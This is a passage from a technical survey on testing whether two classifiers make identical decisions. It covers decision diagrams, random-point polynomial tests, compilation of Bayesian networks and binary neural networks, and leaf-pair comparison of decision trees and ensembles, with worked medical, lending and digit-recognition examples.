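Listing every counterexample is often impractical, because a small diagram can represent billions of them. To find those with a particular property, Bryant recommends writing the property as a second diagram and combining it with the product diagram. For example, a hospital might ask only about patients with a negative urine test. Combining "urine negative" with the product diagram gives a diagram that always outputs 0, which proves that the two models agree on all such patients.

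The program can also count the disagreements exactly without listing them. Let i(v) be the position in the order of the feature tested at node v, and let low and high be the nodes that v leads to for a negative and a positive value. End nodes have position n + 1 and a count of 0 or 1. For every other node,

N(v) = N(low) × 2^(i(low) − i(v) − 1) + N(high) × 2^(i(high) − i(v) − 1),

and the total number of disagreements is N(top) × 2^(i(top) − 1). The powers of two account for features that an edge skips, since each skipped feature doubles the number of inputs. The time is proportional to the size of the diagram.

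For the pregnancy example, the formula gives one disagreement. The recursive formula in Bryant's original paper left out the −1 in each exponent and would have given eight. Darwiche reported the error in 2001.

Suppose the hospital compares the retrained model with a version whose prior is 0.975, which outputs "yes" if the scan or the urine test is positive. The product diagram now tests urine and then the scan, skipping blood, and outputs 1 if urine is positive and the scan is negative. Because the skipped blood test can have either result, the models disagree on two inputs.

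The product diagram doesn't record which model outputs "yes" when the two disagree. To recover this, the program can use the same procedure to build one diagram for inputs where f outputs "yes" and g outputs "no", and another for the reverse. For the hospital's reference model f and retrained model g, the second diagram is always 0, so the retrained model never outputs "yes" where the reference model outputs "no".

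### Calculating the disagreement rate

If the features are independent, the disagreement rate takes one more pass through the diagram. At each node,

D(v) = (1 − p) × D(low) + p × D(high),

where p is the probability that the feature tested at v is positive. End nodes have D = 0 or 1, and the value at the top node is the disagreement rate. Skipped features need no correction, because the probabilities of their values add up to 1. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, note that for all the representations they study, this calculation is fast whenever counting is.

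Test results usually aren't independent. Under the reference model, 64.9% of patients have a positive urine test, 57.1% have a positive blood test and 21.6% have a negative scan. Multiplying these figures gives a disagreement rate of 8.0%, almost twice the correct 4.2%. Patients with positive urine and blood tests are more likely to be pregnant, so they are less likely to have a negative scan.

In a naive Bayes model, the features are independent within each class, so the program can make one pass with the probabilities for pregnant patients and another with those for patients who are not pregnant. Weighting the two results by each group's share of patients gives the correct 4.2%.

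Keeping the groups separate also helps distinguish negative flips, which introduce errors, from positive flips, which correct them. Every flip here is from "yes" to "no", so it is negative if the patient is pregnant and positive if not. If the reference model's probabilities are accurate, negative flips affect 4.1% of all patients and positive flips affect about 0.15%.

### Describing disagreements with prime implicants

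A diagram with thousands of nodes is exact but hard to read, and a list of short rules may be easier. An implicant of the disagreement function is a set of feature values that guarantees a disagreement, whatever values the other features take. It is a prime implicant if dropping any of its values would remove the guarantee.

The disagreement between the reference and retrained models has one prime implicant, "urine positive, blood positive, scan negative." For the version with a prior of 0.975, this rule is still an implicant but no longer prime, because "urine positive, scan negative" is enough to guarantee disagreement. Shih and colleagues use prime implicants to explain a single classifier's decisions, but the definition works for any yes/no function, including whether two classifiers disagree.

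Prime implicants can overlap, so adding up the inputs they cover may count some twice. The reference model's "yes" decisions have two prime implicants, "scan positive" and "urine and blood positive", which both cover a patient with three positive tests. The paths through a diagram never overlap, but they can give more rules or longer ones. The reference diagram has three paths to "yes", compared with two prime implicants.

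The complete list of prime implicants can be too long to read. Suppose two classifiers use 30 equally weighted yes/no features, and one answers "yes" if at least 15 are present while the other requires at least 16. They disagree exactly when 15 are present. A rule that leaves out any feature can't guarantee disagreement, because that feature could change the total. Each of the 155,117,520 disagreeing inputs is therefore a separate prime implicant.

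The product diagram for these classifiers has only 257 nodes, because it has to track only how many features have been present so far. Bryant shows that the diagram of any function that depends only on how many features are present grows no faster than the square of the total number of features. The description "exactly 15 features are present" is also short, but it isn't a list of feature values.

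Darwiche and Marquis show that some functions have short lists of prime implicants but very large diagrams in every feature order. If the list of prime implicants describing the disagreements is long, a team can look at only the shortest or most probable ones and use the product diagram to calculate what share of the disagreements they cover. If no exact diagram is available, the team can learn rules from samples instead.

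### When the feature orders differ

A reduced diagram is unique only for a given feature order, so two identical classifiers can have different diagrams if the orders differ. One solution is to rebuild one diagram in the other's order, but this can make it much larger. Bryant's example is a function that outputs 1 when both features in at least one of n pairs are present. If the order keeps each pair together, the diagram has 2n + 2 nodes. If the first member of every pair comes before all the second members, it has 2^(n+1) nodes, because it needs a separate branch for each combination of the first members' values. With 20 pairs, that is 42 nodes versus about 2.1 million.

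For naive Bayes classifiers, this is usually avoidable, because a team that has both models can compile them in the same order.

Darwiche and Marquis show that a team with only the diagrams can test in polynomial time whether they ever disagree, even when their variable orders differ. However, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can test whether any decision changes from "yes" in one diagram to "no" in the other. Exact counting is at least as hard, because comparing the number of inputs on which both diagrams give "yes" with the number on which the first does would answer the same question.

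Finding one counterexample remains fast. The program sets the first feature to 0 in both diagrams and tests whether they still differ. If they do, it keeps the 0, and otherwise it sets the feature to 1. Repeating this for each remaining feature gives a complete input on which the models disagree.

### Testing equivalence at random points

In a free decision diagram, different paths can test the features in different orders, as long as no path tests a feature twice. Darwiche and Marquis report that nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always decides whether two such diagrams are equivalent. *Equivalence of Free Boolean Graphs can be Decided Probabilistically in Polynomial Time* (Blum, Chandra and Wegman, 1980) gives a polynomial-time test with a small, controllable chance of error.

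The test turns each diagram into a polynomial. The end nodes have values 1 and 0, and a node that tests feature x has the value

V(v) = x × V(high) + (1 − x) × V(low).

If every feature is 0 or 1, the value at the top is the diagram's decision. The same formula also works for other numbers. The test assigns each feature a random number from a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. It then evaluates both diagrams with the same numbers.

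Shen's worked example uses p = 331 and the values 100, 200 and 300. Assigning these to urine, blood and scan in the pregnancy example gives 80 at the reference diagram's blood node and 146 at the top:

100 × 80 + (1 − 100) × 300 = −21,700, which is 146 modulo 331.

The retrained diagram gives 300 and the reference diagram gives 146, so the two models are not equivalent. Reordering the reference diagram to test the scan first changes its structure but not its value. No path tests a feature twice, so the polynomial contains no squares or higher powers of a feature. The decisions on 0/1 inputs completely determine such a polynomial, so equivalent diagrams always give the same value.

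Two inequivalent diagrams can give the same value by chance. Shen shows that with n features, at least (p − 1)^n of the p^n possible points distinguish them, so

probability of missing a difference ≤ 1 − (1 − 1/p)^n ≤ n/p.

After k independent runs, the bound is (n/p)^k.

The pregnancy example shows why this works better than sampling ordinary inputs. The reference polynomial minus the retrained one is

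u × b × (1 − s),

where u, b and s are the values for urine, blood and scan. Among the eight ordinary inputs, this is nonzero only when u = b = 1 and s = 0. In the field with 331 numbers, it is zero only if u = 0, b = 0 or s = 1, so 99.1% of points reveal the difference. An ordinary sampled input tests only itself, whereas the value at a random point generally depends on the decisions for all the inputs.

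The polynomial test's advantage over sampling ordinary inputs grows with the number of features. If two classifiers with 30 yes/no features disagree on a single input, a uniformly sampled input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being that input. With a prime near 2 billion, one run of the polynomial test misses the difference with probability at most about 1.4 in 100 million. Shen calculates that with 100 features, a field of 65,536 numbers and four runs per comparison, the chance of any error in a million comparisons is at most 5.4 in a million. Matching that bound with ordinary inputs would require testing more than 99.999% of the 2^100 possible inputs.

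This bound holds whatever inputs users submit, unlike the 3/n bound for sampled agreements. The randomness comes from the test itself, so rare disagreements are no harder to detect than common ones. However, the test requires the diagrams, because a classifier that can only be queried doesn't accept 200 as the value of a yes/no feature. The test also doesn't show where the models disagree, but a program can find out by setting the features one at a time as before, with a small chance of error at each step.

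### Probabilistic circuits

Similar tests exist for probabilistic circuits, which represent probability distributions instead of decisions. *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (Pote and Meel, 2021) studies circuits in which a logical formula determines which inputs are possible and a weight for each feature determines their relative probabilities.

For one class of these circuits, Pote and Meel adapt a 2002 equivalence test by Darwiche and Huang. The test turns each distribution into a polynomial and evaluates both polynomials at the same random point, with each coordinate chosen from the whole numbers from 1 to n/δ (rounded up). It always accepts equal distributions and rejects different ones with probability at least 1 − δ.

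Two separately trained circuits will rarely have exactly the same distribution, so Pote and Meel also developed a test of closeness. It estimates the total variation distance, which for distributions P and Q is the average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over inputs x drawn from P. With high probability, the test accepts if the distance is below a lower limit and rejects if it is above an upper limit, both chosen by the user. Between the limits, either answer is acceptable. The test was correct on all 475 benchmarks and took less than an hour on each.

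These tests compare distributions, so they don't always show whether two classifiers make the same decisions. For example, pregnancy models with priors of 0.70 and 0.87 have different distributions but make the same decisions. Two circuits that represent the same joint distribution of features and class make the same decisions at the same threshold. If their distributions are only close, decisions near the threshold can differ.

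### More than two classes and numeric features

With more than two classes, reduced diagrams are still unique for a given variable order. The product diagram can keep a separate end node for each pair of classes, such as flu from the reference model and cold from the new one. Counting the inputs that reach each end node gives a complete table of changed predictions by old and new class. A program can also compare the classifiers one class at a time, using Darwiche's formulas for the inputs in each class.

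If a feature has several values, its nodes have one edge per value, and the counting formula multiplies by the number of values of each skipped feature instead of by two. A rule can also become more general by allowing more values of a feature instead of dropping it. Darwiche points out that a rule for blood type A may still hold when widened to "A or B", so a prime implicant can contain a set of allowed values.

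To compare two models with numeric features, a program has to divide each feature's values at every boundary that either model uses. In Darwiche's decision tree, the body mass index (BMI) needed for a "yes" is 30 for people under 18, 27 for those aged 18 to 39, and 25 from age 40. If a new tree moves the first age boundary from 18 to 21, the boundaries from both trees give four age ranges and four BMI ranges. The trees disagree only about people aged 18 to 20 with a BMI of at least 27 but under 30, which is one of the 16 combinations.

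This comparison covers every possible age and BMI, but using both sets of boundaries can create many ranges. Random forests combine many decision trees, and Darwiche has seen some that divide a single feature into thousands of ranges.

Dividing a numeric feature into ranges may change the decisions of a model that uses the feature's exact value. A proof that the simplified models are equivalent then applies to the originals only if each original gives the same decision throughout every combination of ranges.

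## Decision diagrams for other Bayesian networks and for binary neural networks

The naive Bayes compiler works because the rest of the decision depends on the features already tested only through one number, the running log-odds. If features depend on one another within a class, one feature's weight of evidence changes with the values of others, so the running log-odds is no longer enough.

For example, urine and blood tests for pregnancy respond to the same hormone, so their errors tend to coincide. Suppose each test keeps the error rates given earlier, but among patients with a positive urine test, the blood test is positive for 75% of those who are pregnant and 50% of those who are not. A positive blood test then has a weight of log(0.75/0.50) = 0.41 after a positive urine test and 1.76 after a negative one.

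Suppose the running total is 3.0 before a positive blood test and a negative scan. If the urine test was positive, the final log-odds are 3.0 + 0.41 − 2.29 = 1.12, which is below the threshold of 2.20, so the classifier outputs "no". If the urine test was negative, they are 3.0 + 1.76 − 2.29 = 2.47, and the output is "yes". A compiler that merged nodes with the same total would therefore produce a wrong diagram. The dependence also changes the decision for a patient with positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan, whose log-odds drop from 3.33 to 1.93. The classifier now outputs "yes" exactly when the scan is positive.

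Chubarian and Turán show how much more a diagram has to record in a tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier, where each feature can depend on the class and on one other feature. The log-odds gain a term for each linked pair of yes/no features:

log-odds = γ + Σ αᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Each node must record the running total and the value of every tested feature that is linked to an untested one. If the features are tested in a well-chosen order, there are never more than 2 log₃ n of these linked features. For 30 features the limit is six, so recording their values multiplies the number of nodes by at most 2⁶ = 64. The number of possible totals can still grow exponentially, but Chubarian and Turán's small-error approximation for naive Bayes works here too.

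### Networks with hidden variables

In a latent-tree classifier, the class is the root of a tree, the features are the leaves, and hidden variables lie between them. For instance, the two hormone tests could both be children of a hidden variable for the hormone level.

A hidden variable can separate the tested features from the rest, which means that once its value is known, the tested features and the class give no further information about the others. Write u for the values already observed, v for the values still to come, h for a value of the hidden variable and T for the threshold. The classifier answers "yes" exactly when

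Σ (over h) [Pr(c, u, h) − T × Pr(u, h)] × Pr(v | h) ≥ 0.

The part in square brackets depends only on the features already observed. A hidden variable with two values gives two such numbers. If both are positive, the answer is "yes" regardless of the remaining features, and if both are negative, it is "no". Otherwise the remaining decisions depend only on the ratio of the two numbers, so the compiler can again use intervals to find equivalent sub-classifiers. A hidden variable with more values, or a group of several variables, requires more numbers.

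In 2018, Shih and colleagues used this structure to compile latent trees. Their algorithm takes the branch with the fewest features, tests all of them, and moves on to the next branch. In the pregnancy example, it would test the scan first and then the two hormone tests. For n features with at most b values each, the diagram's size grows no faster than b^(3n/4), compared with b^(n/2) for naive Bayes. The exponent is larger because nodes may not merge until all of a branch's features have been tested. Halfway through the features, the diagram can have b^(n/2) nodes, and the next branch can contain half of the remaining features, which multiplies the number by b^(n/4). With 40 yes/no features, the bound is about a billion nodes, compared with about a million for naive Bayes. If the root's branches all have about the same number of features, the bound is also b^(n/2). The experiments used classifiers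 with 15 to 22 features.

*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extended compilation to Bayesian networks in general, again with guarantees on size and running time. The algorithm tests the features in blocks, with a single variable separating each block from the later ones. The hardest problems reported came from Andes, a network of 223 variables, where four classifiers with 22 yes/no features took 3.3 to 7.6 hours each to compile. The finished diagrams had 47 to 5,454 nodes, although each classifier has 4.2 million possible inputs.

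Zhang and Darwiche compiled the same four classifiers in 12 seconds to 32 minutes. Their algorithm allows a group of variables to separate the features, and it stops exploring a partial input as soon as the signs of the bracketed numbers determine the decision. They also tested their algorithm and the 2019 algorithm on 554 problems from five networks, with 13 to 30 features and a four-hour limit per problem. Their algorithm solved 492 of the problems, and the 2019 algorithm solved 166.

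The new algorithm also handles more than two classes, but it outputs a logical formula for each class instead of an ordered diagram. These formulas aren't canonical, so two equivalent classifiers can produce different ones. The quick comparison of reduced diagrams therefore doesn't apply directly.

### Compiling a single neuron

Some neural networks also compute functions of yes/no features. If every input is 0 or 1 and every neuron uses a step activation, each neuron outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example

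1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, the neuron outputs 1 when A or B is 1. If C is 1, both A and B must be 1.

This is the same kind of rule as a naive Bayes decision, so Chan and Darwiche's algorithm can compile it. However, a neuron that reads a 16 × 16 image has 256 inputs, so the bound of 2^(n/2) nodes is 2^128.

If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, Shi and colleagues use a method whose running time and resulting diagram size are proportional to nW, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The method saves time and space because only a small number of sums are possible. With 256 inputs, two-digit weights and a threshold no larger than the sum of the weights, nW is at most about 13 million. The method is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time and the diagram's size grow with the size of the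 numbers, and each extra decimal digit in the weights makes W about ten times larger.

Shi and colleagues apply the method to a trained neuron by multiplying its weights by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals. They tested this on single neurons that tell handwritten zeros from ones. The neurons were 98.6% accurate on average with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

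The diagrams are exact only for the shortened weights, so a proof that two shortened neurons are equivalent doesn't carry over to the originals.

### Combining neurons into a network

Once each neuron is a small logical circuit, connecting the circuits in the same way as the neurons gives a circuit for the whole network. This circuit makes the same decisions as the network, but finding or counting the inputs that produce a given output can still be very slow. Shi and colleagues therefore convert it into a sentential decision diagram (SDD).

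An ordered decision diagram branches on one feature at a time, while an SDD can branch on a set of mutually exclusive conditions about a group of features, such as "A and B are both present" and "at least one is absent". An SDD uses a tree that repeatedly divides the features into groups, rather than a feature order. Every ordered diagram is a special case of an SDD, and for some functions, SDDs are exponentially smaller. A program can still count the inputs with a given output in time proportional to the SDD's size. For a fixed tree, each function also has only one fully simplified SDD.

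The conversion starts at the network's inputs and builds an SDD for each gate from the SDDs of the gates that feed into it. Combining SDDs of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t. Each step is fast if the diagrams are small, but the result can be larger than either, so a long series of steps can take exponential time.

### Two digit classifiers with different robustness

Shi and colleagues applied this method to black-and-white, 16 × 16-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained two networks with the same layers but different random seeds to tell ones from twos. Each network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a single output neuron. They trained the networks with smooth activations, then replaced these with step functions and compiled the resulting networks exactly.

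They then measured robustness, the smallest number of pixels that must change to reverse a decision. The SDDs made it possible to average this over all 2^256 possible images:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
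| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The gap is much smaller on the test images, because nearly all possible images look like static.

To calculate the average, the program first finds the images that stay classified as a one after any single pixel change. It then finds the images that stay inside this smaller set after any single pixel change, and repeats this step with each new set. It counts the images left at each stage to get the number at each level of robustness. The program does the same for the twos.

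The results also prove that the networks are not decision equivalent, since equivalent classifiers would have the same robustness on every image. Any image on which network 1 has a robustness of 27 leads to a counterexample. Changing some set of at most 13 pixels in that image reverses network 2's decision but not network 1's, so the networks must disagree on either the original image or the altered one.

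Shi and colleagues did not count the images on which the two networks disagree. The error rates imply that the networks disagree on between 1.25% and 4.89% of the test images, but they don't determine the rate over all possible images. An exact count looks feasible. The two SDDs have sizes of 3,653 and 440, so combining them would take on the order of 1.6 million steps if both used the same tree of pixel groups.

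### Networks with binary weights

Binarized neural networks restrict the weights and the signals between neurons to +1 and −1. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this restriction to compile these networks without rounding. Each neuron's rule becomes "at least k of these n conditions hold", which takes a diagram of about k × (n − k) nodes. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the worst case is about 154,000 nodes.

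The program compiles the network one layer at a time, considering only the signals that the previous layer can actually produce. The result is one diagram for each class. Zhang and colleagues tried this on classifiers of handwritten digits, using all possible inputs and a limit of eight hours:

| Inputs | Neurons in hidden layers | Test accuracy | Time | Diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.2% | almost zero | 288 |
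| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25.1% | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | 3.0 hours | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | over 8 hours | not finished |

Random guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so the networks that the program could compile in full were poor classifiers. Shi and colleagues' networks had many more inputs but only two classes, and each first-layer neuron took input from just nine pixels.

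BDD4BNN can handle larger networks if it considers only the images that differ from a given image in a few pixels. The largest network tested had 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 50 neurons and 87% accuracy. With up to six changed pixels, the program finished for nine of ten images, taking about three hours on average. Allowing up to six changes gives about 3 × 10^14 images, a minute part of the 2^784 possible ones. Across eight networks, the program finished every case with up to four changes, but only 48 of 80 with six. The number of neurons per layer appeared to affect the amount of computation most.

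Zhang and colleagues analyze one network at a time, but their robustness results also allow some networks to be compared near a particular image. Three of their networks take the same 10 × 10 images as input. One classifies an image of a four correctly after any change of up to three pixels, and another does so after any change of up to two. These two networks therefore give the same class to all 5,051 images that differ from that four in at most two pixels. The third network misclassifies the unaltered image, so it is not equivalent to either of the others.

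An earlier method, from Shih, Darwiche and Choi in 2019, directly tests whether a network is equivalent to its own diagram. It builds a trial diagram from the network's classifications of chosen inputs. A SAT solver, a program that looks for inputs satisfying a logical formula, then searches for an input on which the two disagree. Each such input helps correct the diagram, and when the solver proves that none exists, the diagram is equivalent to the network. According to Zhang and colleagues, a diagram with n nodes can require about 6n² classifications, or six million for 1,000 nodes. The method took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons on a restricted domain, while BDD4BNN took about three seconds for a larger network.

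### Where compilation stops

Diagram growth is the most common limit. It stopped BDD4BNN at 64 inputs on the full input space and Shi and colleagues' single neurons at five digits of precision. For Bayesian networks, computing the probabilities with Zhang and Darwiche's method can also take time exponential in the size of the largest group of variables that must be handled together.

Feature order is another limit. Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. When comparing two models, the best order for one may be bad for the other.

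In *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) build a neuron's diagram from the top, picking a feature for each level as they go instead of choosing an order in advance. They merge nodes where the neuron outputs 1 for similar shares of inputs. The diagram is small if the neuron's weighted sum never comes close to its threshold. However, the method has to process all 2^n possible inputs to a neuron that takes n features, which is easy for a filter that takes nine pixels (512 inputs) but impossible for a neuron that takes 256.

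Continuous inputs cause a different problem because dividing each feature into ranges works for a decision tree but doesn't generally work for a neuron, which adds its inputs together. If a neuron outputs 1 when x + y ≥ 1, the boundary is a sloping line, and no finite division of x and y into ranges can reproduce it exactly. Common activations such as ReLU also output a range of values instead of 0 or 1, so the neurons no longer compute yes/no functions. Comparing such networks exactly requires a method that works with real numbers directly.

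## Comparing decision trees and tree ensembles

Dividing numeric features into ranges is exact for a decision tree, because each question in the tree compares one feature with one threshold. The answers on the way to a leaf, an end point labeled with a class, set lower or upper limits on some features, so each leaf covers a box of inputs. A tree's boxes never overlap, and together they cover every possible input.

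Two trees disagree exactly where a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other and the two leaves have different classes. Let a₁ and b₁ be the lower and upper limits that one leaf places on a feature, and a₂ and b₂ the limits from the other. The leaves overlap if, for every feature,

max(a₁, a₂) < min(b₁, b₂).

If a feature takes only whole numbers, the overlap must also contain one. A range from 2.3 to 2.7 children describes nobody.

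### The leaf-pair test on two small trees

Suppose a lender has two decision trees that use an applicant's income and existing debt, each between 0 and 100 thousand dollars. The reference tree declines anyone with an income below 40 and approves the rest if their debt is below 30. The new tree declines anyone with a debt of 40 or more and approves the rest if their income is at least 50.

Each tree has three leaves, which makes nine pairs. Five pairs have matching classes and can't cause a disagreement. The table lists the other four.

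| Leaf of the reference tree | Leaf of the new tree | Overlap | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline: income below 40 | Approve: income at least 50, debt below 40 | none | 0 |
| Approve: income at least 40, debt below 30 | Decline: debt at least 40 | none | 0 |
| Approve: income at least 40, debt below 30 | Decline: income below 50, debt below 40 | income 40 to 50, debt below 30 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| Decline: income at least 40, debt at least 30 | Approve: income at least 50, debt below 40 | income at least 50, debt 30 to 40 | 50 × 10 = 500 |

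The disagreement region consists of two boxes with a total area of 800 out of 10,000, or 8%. In the first box, the new tree declines applicants and the reference tree approves them. In the second, the decisions are reversed. Because the boxes can't overlap, the lender can find the disagreement rate by adding the shares of applicants in the two boxes.

The test stays fast for larger trees. Two trees with 100 leaves each have 10,000 pairs to check. Dividing every feature at every threshold, as in the age and body mass index example, could produce about 10^26 combinations if the trees use 30 features. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, give a bound on the running time for trees with n₁ and n₂ nodes. It is proportional to at most

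n₁ × n₂ × min(n₁, n₂).

They compared large trees with copies in which they had changed the class of one leaf. The test took 3.7 seconds for trees of 1,203 nodes and 469 seconds for trees of 6,003 nodes. Five times as many nodes took about 125 times as long, which matches the bound. They also cite an unpublished 1998 report by Zantema that gives an earlier polynomial-time method for trees with two classes and two branches per node.

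The same test would be slow for free decision diagrams. A tree has one path per leaf, but a diagram's branches can rejoin, so even a small diagram can have an enormous number of paths.

### How many near-optimal trees are duplicates

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different trees make identical decisions. The paper's term for this is predictive equivalence, which is the same as decision equivalence. For each dataset, a program listed every tree with at most three questions per path and a score within 0.02 of the best. The score is the error rate on the training data plus 0.01 per leaf.

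To find the duplicates, they turned each tree into a logical formula, an OR of ANDs, and shortened it as far as possible. They counted two trees as equivalent if their shortened formulas matched. The table gives averages over five divisions of each dataset. The third column leaves out trees with a last question whose two answers lead to the same class.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless last questions | Different decision functions |
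|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest within two years) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (whether a person accepts one) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality (high or low) | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (malignant or benign tumor) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Counting trees greatly overstates how many different ways there are to make near-optimal decisions, because many of the trees share a decision function. Keeping one tree per decision function would leave between 8% and 20% of the trees. Pointless questions explain much of the duplication, but 40% to 61% of the trees without them were still redundant. On seven of eight further datasets, the number of decision functions was 12% to 34% of the number of trees. The exception was an easy flower-classification task with only two near-optimal trees.

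Marques-Silva and Ignatiev criticize the shortening step as slow and unreliable. It uses the Quine–McCluskey method from the 1950s. The method lists all the prime implicants for a class, then chooses a smallest set of them that covers every input in the class. They construct trees with 6r + 3 nodes that have at least 2^r prime implicants. They stopped a standard implementation after it had run for 42 hours on a 45-node tree of this kind.

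A tree may also have more than one shortest formula. Suppose a tree predicts "yes" unless three yes/no features a, b and c all have the same value. One shortest formula is "a but not b, or b but not c, or c but not a". Another is "b but not a, or c but not b, or a but not c". If the program picks one formula for one tree and the other for an equivalent tree, it will wrongly report that the trees differ.

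McTavish and colleagues proved their method correct provided that the program always makes the same choice among equally short formulas. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept the proof but argue that nobody has formally shown the software meets this condition. They add that McTavish and colleagues inspected the code and tested its results.

The objection hardly affects the counts in the table. An error could only make equivalent trees look different, so any error would make the table undercount duplicates. Running time wasn't a problem here, because trees this shallow test at most seven different conditions, but in a later experiment with deeper trees, runs on two datasets didn't finish within 12 hours.

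The leaf-pair test avoids both problems, but it compares two trees at a time, and the 24,052 Wisconsin trees form 289 million pairs. A standard form needs only one conversion per tree. For small trees, the complete sorted list of prime implicants or a reduced decision diagram would work, since both are unique.

### Variable importance and missing values

Equivalent trees can still differ in which features appear to matter. Suppose the correct label is "yes" only when features x and y are both present, and all four combinations are equally common. One tree splits on x first and the other on y first.

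A common measure, Gini importance, scores each feature by how much its questions reduce impurity. In a group where a share p of cases are "yes", the impurity is 2p(1 − p). At the start p is 1/4, so the impurity is 0.375. Asking about x splits the cases in half. The half without x are all "no", so their impurity is zero. In the other half p is 1/2 and the impurity is 0.5, so the average falls to 0.25 and x scores 0.125. Asking about y then removes the remaining 0.25, so y appears twice as important as x in this tree and half as important in the other.

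Measures that depend only on a model's decisions don't have this problem. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy falls. Duplicates can still distort an average over many trees, because a decision function that many trees share counts many times. In a simulation with known importances, McTavish and colleagues reduced the error of one such average by 22% to 23% by removing the duplicates.

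The order of questions also matters when a value is missing. If x is unknown and y is known to be absent, the answer must be "no". The tree that starts with y gives this answer, while the one that starts with x can't get past its first question. Software often fills in a guess for x, which isn't needed here.

McTavish and colleagues describe a rule that removes the difference. When the value needed at a node is missing, the program follows both branches and answers if every leaf it reaches has the same class. When they deleted half of all feature values at random, the program could answer with certainty in 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as when it followed a single path.

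A proof that two trees are equivalent on complete inputs doesn't cover inputs with missing values. If each tree has a fixed rule for missing values, a team can treat "missing" as one more value of each feature and run the leaf-pair test on this larger domain.

### Why ensembles are harder to compare

An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data, then takes a majority vote or averages the predictions. Boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, then adds up the trees' scores. Knowing which leaf an input reaches in one tree is not enough to determine the ensemble's decision, because the decision also depends on the other trees.

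A tree ensemble gives the same output for all inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree. With B trees of depth d, there are up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves, or about 10^75 for 25 trees of depth 10. Many combinations are impossible because their conditions conflict, as when one tree requires x ≤ 0 and another requires x > 5, but the number that remain can still be very large.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, proved that checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes/no variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "x₁ is yes, or x₂ is no, or x₅ is yes".

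One can turn a list of k clauses into an ensemble by building a small tree for each clause, which votes "yes" if the clause holds, and adding k − 1 trees that always vote "no". The majority is "yes" only if all k clauses hold, so the ensemble is equivalent to a tree with a single "no" leaf exactly when no assignment satisfies every clause. Testing whether an ensemble is equivalent to a single tree is coNP-complete, as is testing equivalence for ReLU networks, even when no tree has depth greater than three. Comparing two ensembles is at least as hard because a single tree is an ensemble of one.

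### Building one tree that matches an ensemble

Vidal and colleagues also show how to build the smallest single tree that makes the same decisions as an ensemble. Their program divides the input space into cells at every threshold that any tree uses, so the ensemble's decision is constant within each cell. For a rectangular region R of cells, let D(R) be the depth of the shallowest tree that is correct throughout R. If every cell in R has the same class, D(R) = 0. Otherwise,

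D(R) = 1 + the minimum, over all ways to split R in two, of max(D(left part), D(right part)).

The program starts with the whole input space, works through smaller and smaller regions, and stores each result for reuse. Eight features with nine thresholds each would give about 8 × 10^13 regions. The program skips most of them because a region always needs a tree at least as deep as any part of it does.

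Vidal and colleagues tested the method on random forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives averages for a version that minimizes the number of leaves instead of the depth.

| Dataset | Features | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest equivalent tree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 8 | 43 | 12 | 0.01 seconds |
| COMPAS | 12 | 47 | 37 | 0.1 seconds |
| FICO | 17 | 47 | 39 | 0.2 seconds |
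| Pima Diabetes | 8 | 54 | 170 | 18 seconds |
| Seeds | 7 | 56 | 215 | 6 seconds |
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 61 | 890 | 23 minutes |

For three of the datasets, the equivalent tree has fewer leaves than the forest it replaces. After converting two forests to trees, a team could run the leaf-pair test to list the boxes where the forests disagree. Two trees with 890 leaves each form about 790,000 pairs, few enough that the conversion would take longer than the test.

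A faster version of the program still guarantees an equivalent tree, but not the smallest one. It samples 1,000 cells in a region and splits the region if their classes differ. If the classes all match, an optimization program called a solver checks whether the remaining cells match too. The faster version took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 234 seconds for the smallest tree, and produced about 20% more leaves. It also finished within a minute on a dataset with 50 features.

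Many of the leaves cover inputs that never occur. In another version of the experiment, Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training examples on one side, which shrank the average tree from 567 leaves to 33. Average accuracy barely changed, but the smaller trees were no longer guaranteed to match the forests. *PACE* (2026) notes that an exactly equivalent tree may remain large in practice.

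### Enumerating the possible leaf combinations

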